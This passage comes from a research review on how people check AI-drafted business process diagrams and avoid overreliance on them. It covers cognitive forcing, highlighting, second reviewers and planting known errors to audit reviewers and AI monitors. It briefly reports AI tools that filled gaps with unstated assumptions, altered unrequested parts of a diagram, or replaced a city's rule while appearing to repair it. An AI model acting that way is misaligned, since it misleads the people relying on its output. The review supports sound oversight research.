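The nearest equivalent to the clerk's question comes from research on temporal rules, which state what must happen and in what order. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that keeps a list of every rule consistent with the user's answers so far. It compares its current best rule with a rival, finds a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the user whether the sequence is acceptable. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. If the user rejects "pick up, pick up, deliver", the software removes every rule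 that allows it.

The software found the right rule for all 36 targets when it compared every rival. It started with ten labelled sequences and needed about six more answers on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidate rules. When it used only sequences that could really occur, it needed two or three. But a program gave all the answers and never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Roy and Huang describe earlier work by Gavran and colleagues that put such questions about robot tasks to users.

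*ExPairT-LLM* (2025) finds inputs on which candidate programs differ, then has a language model instead of a person decide which program is right. This saves the reviewer's time, but the language model can judge only from the written request. If the request doesn't mention that the firm pays trusted suppliers first, only someone who works there can supply that fact.

#### A hundred diagrams of the same policy

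Among studies of process models, *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (Matei, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. The researchers had GPT-5.1 draw 100 BPMN diagrams from each of two Japanese cities' policies on preventing diabetic kidney disease. They then ran every diagram on the same made-up patients and compared results such as how many people the city would notify.

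The results fell into several groups. The researchers took diagrams from two common groups, found the first step where the diagrams treated a patient differently, and traced the difference to the gateway responsible and the passage it was based on. In the first city's policy, one diagram admitted only patients who met both a laboratory criterion and a criterion based on medical receipts, while another admitted patients who met either.

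That could be put to the city's health staff almost as it stands, as the question of whether to invite a patient who meets only one of the criteria. The researchers didn't ask anyone, and had the language model decide from a Tokyo guideline and rewrite the policy. More than 90% of the new diagrams for the first city then gave the same result, as did 70% of those for the second.

Matei and colleagues accept that agreement among the diagrams doesn't prove they are correct, and their own repair is an example. The first city's text set a kidney-function range of 30 to 60, while the repaired text requires a value below 45. A diabetic patient with a value of 50 and no other sign of kidney damage would have qualified before the repair but not after it. The repair had replaced part of the city's rule with Tokyo's, and the diagrams then agreed on the replacement. Someone who knew the city's programme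 would have had a good chance of noticing the change if the software had shown them that patient.

#### Simulation and animation

Ordinary modelling software can already run a diagram. Camunda's *Token simulation* shows tokens moving along the arrows of a BPMN diagram. The company describes it as a learning tool and has a separate mode for testing how a process would really execute. *The Case for BPMN Token Simulation* (Rehwaldt, 2023) also presents it as a way to learn the notation. *DisCoveR* (2020) describes a commercial portal for rule-based process models that lets several people simulate a process together and shows the run so far as a simple flowchart.

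These tools help a reviewer see what one diagram does, but the reviewer has to decide which case to try. A clerk who tries a 5,000-euro invoice on Candidate C would still have to notice from the moving tokens that the payment can finish before the approval.

Researchers have long studied how to find cases to try. In *A systematic literature review on process model testing*, Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma (2015) counted more than 31 publications that focused on generating test cases for process models. But that research was meant to support modelling experts, not to help a clerk choose between diagrams.

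Experiments with animated diagrams have tested understanding, with mixed results:

- Aysolmaz and Reijers (2021), in *Animation as a dynamic visualization technique for improving process model comprehension*, found that animation improved comprehension. The effect followed a U-shape across levels of modelling expertise, which suggests that people in the middle gained least.
- *Facilitating the Comprehension of Business Process Models for Unexperienced Modelers* reports a significant effect on comprehension among 229 participants.
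- Maslov, Poelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Process Patterns in BPMN to Novice Modelers via Token Animations*, found no significant direct gain among 140 participants. The animations did reduce the effort of making sense of the presentation, and lower effort went with better comprehension.

Someone who understands a diagram better should be more likely to notice an early payment, but none of these experiments tested that. An animation that plays the usual case smoothly could make a faulty diagram more convincing.

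Conversational tools that draw diagrams could ask the questions themselves, but at least one doesn't. Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, gave five process modelling experts two weeks with such a tool. The experts reported that when a description was ambiguous, the tool asked no clarifying questions and filled the gaps with unstated assumptions. A question about a specific invoice would reveal such assumptions. The experts also warned that people without modelling experience can't readily detect the errors. The study included only five people from one organisation, so its findings may not apply to all such tools.

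### From short functions to real work

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, presents this approach as part of a larger aim to turn what a user informally wants into specifications that software can check. Lahiri helped develop TiCoder and advocates the idea, but says openly that the research is at an early stage.

The simplest specification is an example that the user has approved. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or just 1, 3, 4. They can settle this in seconds by choosing between the two results. The most complete specifications are full logical ones, which cover every possible input but require users to read formal text again instead of judging behaviour. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned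 an empty list would have satisfied it. An automatic check found the gap by altering the expected outputs. A person could also have found it if asked whether an empty result was acceptable for two lists that overlap.

Lahiri calls the TiCoder experiment small-scale. The article describes its 15 participants as professional developers, but nine of them worked or studied at universities. Lahiri also notes that most results so far come from short, self-contained programs. Real software changes over time and interacts with other software, so a single input and output often can't capture what the user wants. Most work also involves changing something that already exists. If a firm raises its approval limit from 1,000 to 2,000 euros, for example, the questions need to cover what should change and what should stay the same.

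Another obstacle is that the software needs enough different candidates to find disagreements, and Lahiri warns that generating them becomes expensive for large pieces of code. Diagrams of everyday processes are smaller than most programs, and Matei and colleagues generated 100 for each policy. The domain expert's patience is probably a tighter limit than the expense. A process with 45 tasks could produce dozens of disagreements, most of them trivial, and Lahiri lists choosing the questions that prevent the most errors as an open problem.

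## Which changes to the review screen reduce overreliance?

The best-supported way to reduce overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's. The evidence for highlighting and explanations is weaker, and some versions led people to accept more wrong answers. All the measures below change only what the screen shows or when it shows it, and the reviewer still reads the output.

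### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means using interface features to interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's answer. A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and has a reason to look again if they differ.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. With cognitive forcing, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The results for picking out the ingredient were:

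| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

Forcing helped on meals where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI did much better on those meals. Forcing made no difference across all meals, so it must have lowered accuracy where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% judging from the figures. For the full decision, including the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

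Participants also found the system more complex when it used forcing. Those who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a firm that chooses a review screen by user ratings may not get the one that best reduces overreliance.

The three kinds of forcing didn't differ reliably. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested only the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation. The main analysis included 218 trainee teachers, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

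When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it got 53.5% right, about the same as a group without AI, while those who saw the advice first got 37.3% right. When the advice was sound, those who answered first scored 65.2% and those who saw the advice first scored 66.2%. If the true loss is one point, answering first improves overall accuracy once more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. But the data are also compatible with a loss of around 12 points.

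Letting people decide when to see advice seems less useful. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When the advice was optional, they asked for it in 27% of cases. Their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw it, and they did slightly worse on cases where the AI was right. The AI made so few errors that the experiment is a weak test of overreliance.

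Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing measures didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among participants who didn't enjoy demanding thought.

#### A test on step-by-step plans

The experiment closest to process models is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 214 people reviewed plans that an AI had written for tasks such as summarising a news article, along with the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans had an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Everyone rated the plan and draft first, so the cognitive forcing came after they had seen the AI's answer. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in one of the steps, a second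 had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The researchers conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. It worked better than the "what if" question, but neither was significantly better than no question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although the group asked it missed the most errors.

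A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order, with less accurate feedback for the assumptions question than for no question. It also reverses the difference between plans with and without errors. The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in this analysis. If so, it would support the assumptions question. Unless someone confirms this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

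For the invoice process, the screen could ask the clerk what has to happen before the firm pays a large invoice, and only then show the diagram. The clerk can answer in a sentence, without drawing anything. This extra work should come before the verdict, because requiring a correction after each rejection made people in *Bias in the Loop* reject less often.

### Withholding doubtful output

Software can also hide the parts of its output that it is unsure about and leave those decisions to the person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating patients for severe breathing problems. An AI predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and a patient could have several of these at once. For the predictions that the software would withhold,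 nearly all of them wrong, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and more than they did without AI. Some may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used AI tools at work seemed to avoid this problem, but they were also older and more often physicians.

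The experiment probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some incorrect ones.

A process diagram could have a marked gap where the description doesn't say what happens to refused invoices. The clinicians' results suggest that some reviewers would read the gap as "nothing happens". It would be safer to ask the clerk what the firm does when a manager refuses an invoice.

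### Highlighting uncertain parts

Highlighting leaves everything visible and marks the parts most likely to be wrong, but those parts are hard to identify. Language models calculate a probability for each word they write, and the simplest tools highlight the improbable words. A correct word can still be improbable if other words would have worked equally well. "Pay invoice" might be highlighted because "Settle invoice" was also possible, while an arrow that puts the steps in their usual order would not be, even if the firm being modelled does them in a different order.

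Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers who had to correct generated code:

| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Improbable words | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Parts that programmers would probably edit | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Highlighting improbable words in code had no benefit. Highlighting likely edits made programmers faster than highlighting improbable words did, but the differences in how many tests their code passed could be due to chance. The researchers predicted the edits by watching other programmers correct the same code, which a firm couldn't do for a new diagram.

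One program was supposed to write numbers in base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The edit highlights marked only that zero, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return". Deleting the zero made the program pass all the tests, but it still failed in one rare case they didn't cover. A good highlight can lead a reviewer to fix the obvious error and stop looking for others.

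Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the answers from 67% to 73%, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. When another version showed the uncertainty of each reasoning step, people opened the sources in 32% of cases instead of 56% and searched the web less. None of the displays made people more accurate.

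Parts without a highlight can also look as if someone has checked them. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns about this and notes that its method is weakest when a language model confidently repeats the same false claim.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the AI's reasons for an answer so that the reviewer can reject the answer if the reasons are bad. Researchers disagree about whether this works. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly argues that explanations help only if they make checking the answer easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

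Other studies found that explanations increase overreliance. Kokje and colleagues cite several and suggest that people trust an AI more just because it gives an explanation. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy.

Marking the facts that an answer uses can speed up checking but lead reviewers to miss more wrong answers. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions. For some students, the language model had marked the facts in the question and the places where its answer used them. These students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognised more of the correct answers (84% against 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% against 72%). If 80 out of 100 answers were correct, students with the marks would reject 12 correct answers instead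 of 17, but accept 9 wrong ones instead of about 6.

The effort argument is still plausible, but the explanation has to make the error easier to see. In an experiment described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A consistent explanation lacks this warning sign. If the software's explanation is that Candidate C runs payment and approval in parallel to save time, that sounds sensible, but the clerk can't learn from it whether the firm allows this.

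Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. That may not be true of a clerk who can't read the diagram.

### Highlighting differences between candidates

When a reviewer has several candidates, software can mark where they differ, which saves the reviewer from slowly comparing diagrams. But it has to mark the differences that matter. If it only compared arrows, it would mark six in Candidate B and six in Candidate C as missing from Candidate A, so B and C would look equally different from A even though B is correct and C is faulty.

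A better tool would first match renamed and split tasks, which software that asks about behaviour also has to do. The tool could then mark only the early payment in C.

The evidence for this is indirect. The result on inconsistent explanations suggests that people can use contradictions as a warning. But in the study by Lee and colleagues, disagreement between passages made participants more cautious without making them better at telling correct information from incorrect. The marks also can't show what is missing from every candidate.

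Marking differences between versions of the same diagram may be more useful. The modelling experts in Lauer and colleagues' study reported that when they asked for a change, the tool sometimes altered parts they hadn't mentioned. A reviewer who has already approved the rest of the diagram is unlikely to reread it.

### Checking the notation first

Software can check every draft against the rules of BPMN and send faulty ones back before a person sees them. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the diagram matches the real process. Matei and colleagues' system already sends back diagrams that don't run, so the method works as a filter. That doesn't show that reviewers then find more of the semantic errors, and a label such as "passed all checks" could make them less careful.

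Automatic repair carries another risk. Suppose an exclusive gateway sends large invoices to the manager and lets small ones skip approval, but the two paths meet at a parallel gateway. This is a deadlock, which software can repair in two ways:

- It can make the second gateway exclusive, which gives the correct process.
- It can make the first gateway parallel, which sends every invoice to the manager, even one for 20 euros.

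Both diagrams run, but the second repair turns an error that software can detect into one that only a person can find. The screen should therefore show what the software changed as well as the repaired diagram.

### Turning the diagram into sentences

Leopold and colleagues developed a method that turns diagrams into text for people who can't read the notation. Software follows the arrows and writes a sentence for each step or decision, so readers don't need to know what symbols such as the plus sign mean.

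Text didn't improve accuracy in Siu and colleagues' experiment, and neither did English comments in Kaufman and colleagues'. But the programmers in the second experiment could already read code, and someone who can't read a diagram has more to gain from a translation.

The wording probably matters a lot. "The clerk pays the invoice while the manager approves it" is a fair description of Candidate C, but a busy reader could easily miss the problem. "The clerk may pay before the manager has approved" makes the problem clear. A long process also produces a long text, which makes it harder to see how the branches fit together.

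The sentences must come from the diagram alone. If a language model is also given the original description, its sentences may reflect what the firm asked for instead of what the diagram allows. The clerk would then approve a faulty diagram because the text attached to it is correct.

### What modelling professionals asked for

In a focus group of five experts, Lauer and colleagues' BPMN assistant scored 67 out of 100 for usability, close to the benchmark of 68 for chatbots, but only 49% for trust. The experts gave their lowest trust rating, 1.8 out of 5, to whether they could rely on the output to be correct.

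The experts wanted the assistant to ask clarifying questions, to check diagrams against the BPMN standard and their organisation's conventions (such as how to word labels), and to correct any violations. The researchers recommended highlighting uncertain parts, which the experts had not requested.

These are five people's opinions, and Lauer and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the changes would stop people from accepting wrong diagrams. The experts' requests still seem more promising than the highlighting, which has helped little in experiments.

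### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they reduce overreliance.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost | Tried on process models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, such as answering first | Two positive experiments, some failures | Effort, and perhaps some loss when the AI is right | No, but Ghosh and colleagues tried questions about written plans after people had seen them |
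| Withholding doubtful output | One experiment with a partial benefit, under favourable conditions | Omissions | No |
| Explanations | Many experiments with conflicting results | Unearned trust | Not in these experiments |
| Highlighting uncertain parts | Faster work in one experiment, no reliable gain in accuracy | Unmarked parts look checked | Proposed only |
| Highlighting differences | Indirect | Shared errors stay hidden | Software can trace differences, but the evidence on reviewers comes from other tasks |
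| Notation checks first | Strong for removing invalid drafts, indirect for overreliance | False reassurance | Yes, as a filter |
| Sentences instead of symbols | No gain in two related experiments | Length and misleading wording | Yes, as software |

Notation checks rank low as a remedy for overreliance, but they are still worth running first because a reviewer can't wrongly accept a draft that the software has already sent back.

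## What can training and working arrangements do?

Training seems to work best when people practise on the kinds of error they will later have to catch, because lessons about one kind carry over poorly to others. Working arrangements such as a second reviewer can also help, but people may check less when they know someone else is checking too. An organisation therefore has to test whether its own arrangement catches errors.

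### Requiring examples before a verdict

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people check specifications better if they first have to construct examples of what a specification allows. The task resembled Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment. A robot had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of an opponent, and participants judged whether every route that obeyed the specification would win.

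All 55 participants, most of them members of the public, learned the notation from videos, a tutorial and practice questions, then judged ten specifications each. One group only gave verdicts, while two others had to draw routes on the screen first. These two groups needed three winning routes that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". For one of them, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

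| Task | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes first, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes first, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Every group beat the 50% chance rate, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. Drawing routes took nearly twice as long for no reliable gain. The groups were small, especially after the researchers excluded eight people who gave up, and the effect of drawing routes with feedback could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. A single session may also be too short, since much of the research showing strong benefits from this kind of learning followed students for a semester or more.

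The 62% to 67% isn't an improvement on the 45% in the earlier experiment, because guessing would have scored lower there (33%). Participants in the new experiment did not do reliably worse on invalid specifications, so affirmation bias may depend on the task, or the sample may have been too small to show it.

The exercise may have misled some people, because drawing three winning routes doesn't prove that a specification is valid. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but reached the wrong conclusion.

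Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find edge cases, in which the rules hold but the result is still unacceptable. The idea is promising but untested. They wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who do this for a living, would make better reviewers. One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. Similarly, a clerk could imagine a colleague who wants to pay a 5,000-euro invoice without approval, and look for a path through the diagram that allows it.

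### Practising on the software's failures

Experiencing a failure can have more effect than being warned that failures happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half experienced failures in training, when the aid missed two of ten faults.

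In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and later gave one false diagnosis. The results for the 23 students who completed the experiment were:

| | Warned only | Warned and trained on missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

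Training on missed faults helped students notice the next fault, but it did not protect them from a false diagnosis. Students who had only received a warning caught up after the first fault they missed, so they learned about as much from one failure as the others had from the training. At work, however, such a failure might lead a firm to pay an invoice wrongly.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Practice on false diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them more watchful while the aid was silent. If the same holds for process models, reviewers who have practised on misplaced payments may still overlook a missing step for refused invoices. Training should include both misplaced and missing steps.

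A larger experiment shows that practice on the right kind of error can help. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students with a similar simulation. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen a false diagnosis at the start. The direction of the effect is clear, but the numbers are too small to show its size.

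Five of those 11 students had looked at all the information that contradicted the aid, but four of the five seem not to have fully taken it in. A record that a reviewer opened every part of a diagram is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the later result if "prevent" means "eliminate". Practice seems to make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but some still do.

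#### What should the training cover?

A firm could spend a training day on the notation, on how language models go wrong, or on faulty diagrams.

Someone who can't read a parallel gateway needs to learn the notation first, but this isn't enough. Everyone in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had learned the notation, and they still got about a third of their verdicts wrong. The experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the teaching helped.

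Twenty hours of general AI training didn't fully protect the doctors from planted errors, but warning people about possible errors can make them check more. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues had people choose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' data more intensively. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this is only a correlation.

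Practice on faulty diagrams has the best support, although the evidence comes from a spacecraft simulation. Such practice should help most after people have learned the notation. The training set would need correct diagrams too, or people could learn to reject every diagram.

### Making people feel responsible

Telling reviewers that they are responsible for the decision seems to achieve little. It did not make Kupfer and colleagues' participants check more.

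In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues similarly report that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automated aids checked them more and made fewer errors. But in another account of research with pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. The difference appeared only between pilots who said they felt accountable and those who didn't. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

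Asking reviewers to sign under the diagram is therefore unlikely to make careless ones check it more thoroughly. There is better evidence that individual feedback on errors helps, at least when people work in pairs.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong diagrams and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. But each may rely on the other to find the errors, which psychologists call social loafing.

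*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants checked an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. When people with partners expected only the team's performance to count, they made fewer checks and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone. When they expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals.

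In the example, a 25% drop would reduce each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 45%, and the pair's from 84% to 70%. The pair would do even worse if both tended to miss the same errors. An accounts clerk and an experienced modeller should make a better pair than two clerks, because the clerk knows the firm's rules and the modeller can read the symbols. They should record their verdicts separately before they talk, so that neither just copies the other.

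A second reviewer also adds false rejections if both reviewers have to approve a diagram. The next table uses the acceptance rates of the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study to estimate the outcomes for 100 drafts, 80 of them correct, if the reviewers' errors are unrelated.

| | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 59 | 10 |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 44 | 5 |

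The second reviewer blocks five more wrong drafts but also 15 more correct ones. This may be worthwhile for a payment process but not for a low-stakes one. Pairs could recover some of the correct drafts by discussing their disagreements.

### When drafts arrive faster than people can review them

Language models produce drafts quickly, but careful review still takes time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month.

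Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, so the company moved much of the work to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With a human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

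The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. Someone can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but we would expect this pattern if reviewers were skimming.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results might mean that the lost human review had not been catching much, but they don't prove it.

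Reversions are a poor measure of missed errors, though. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it, so an error that nobody has found counts as a success. The changes that the company labelled as AI-written may also have been safer to begin with, and counting reversions doesn't detect code that works today but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harm to quality.

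A faulty process model could go unnoticed even longer than faulty code. With Candidate C, people might not notice a problem until the manager refuses an invoice that the clerk has already paid.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for each AI-generated output, whether and how a person reviewed it, which defects came to light later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. These records would show whether human review makes a difference, but would leave out undiscovered defects. A careful second review of a random sample would find some of those.

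The decline in human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically less likely to get a formal review from another person, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

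He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. They didn't test a limit on workload, but the case for one is strong. If a firm generates 40 diagrams a week and has time to check ten properly, it would probably do better to check the ten that control payments than to skim all 40.

### Planting known errors in the queue

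Airports have long dealt with the problem of rare errors. Weapons and bombs seldom appear in luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a pre-recorded image of a threat into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener gets feedback on whether they found it, and the airport gets a record of how many planted threats each screener finds.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take further training and pass a test before returning to work.

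The planted images can also be unconvincing. In ratings by 51 screeners, 34% of 600 images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats added to loose items in a tray but 8% of those added to bags. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, their score will overstate how well they find real weapons.

#### Do planted errors make people better reviewers?

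Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for the letter T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

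However, the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A firm that plants only misplaced payments shouldn't expect its reviewers to find more missing steps.

Other remedies for missing rare targets have been less successful. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, and that studies of adding a second searcher have had mixed results. Asking people which item most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it returned when they also had to decide whether that item was the target. Asking clerks to pick the most suspicious step in each diagram might therefore direct their attention without making their final verdict more reliable.

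#### How to plant errors in process models

A firm could add faulty diagrams to the review queue, which should make errors seem less rare to reviewers. For example, it could take an approved diagram and move the payment ahead of the approval. Afterwards it should tell the reviewer about the error and make sure nobody can use the diagram. If a reviewer sees 100 drafts a month, two of them wrong, adding eight faulty ones would mean eight extra reviews but raise the error rate from 2% to about 9%.

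Planted errors have to be realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI systems found them too easily. To make good ones, the project also had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. For process models, this would mean removing the step for refused invoices as well as adding absurd tasks like the clerk's cigarette break.

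*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout AI agents' work and counting those that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers catch. This would also suit process models that go through a rule checker before human review. If the checker removes every planted deadlock, the test shows that the whole system catches deadlocks, but not whether the clerk would have noticed one.

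### How to test reviewers

A perfect score on a short test does not show that a reviewer rarely misses errors. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of about 10%, because someone who misses one error in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9^30). To show with similar confidence that a reviewer misses no more than 1%, a firm would need about 300 planted errors without a miss. At eight planted errors a month, even 30 would take almost four months, so pooling the results of several reviewers may be more practical.

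Comparisons between groups need even more data. Suppose a firm wants to know whether training raises accuracy from 40% to 60%. With one judgement per person, it would need about 94 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 45% and 55% would require about 390 people per group.

The test needs fewer people if each one makes several judgements, but ten judgements by one person give less information than one judgement each by ten people. If the correlation between a person's judgements is 0.1, about 18 people per group making ten judgements each would give roughly the same precision as 94 making one each. The test should also use many different diagrams, or the result may depend on one unusually easy error.

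#### Separating skill from readiness to accept

A test also needs correct drafts, to tell better judges from harsher ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the results into separate measures of skill and of readiness to accept. Let *H* be the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects and *F* the share of correct drafts that they reject. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

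- Skill: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Readiness to accept: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means the reviewer can't tell wrong drafts from correct ones. A positive *c* means they lean towards accepting drafts, and a negative *c* means they lean towards rejecting them.

In *EduPanel* (2026), for example, education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The table compares the experts' results with those of Kaufman and colleagues' programmers and of a hypothetical reviewer who rejects 30% of drafts at random.

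| Reviewers | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Skill (*d′*) | Readiness to accept (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education experts | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Programmers | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Random rejection | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |

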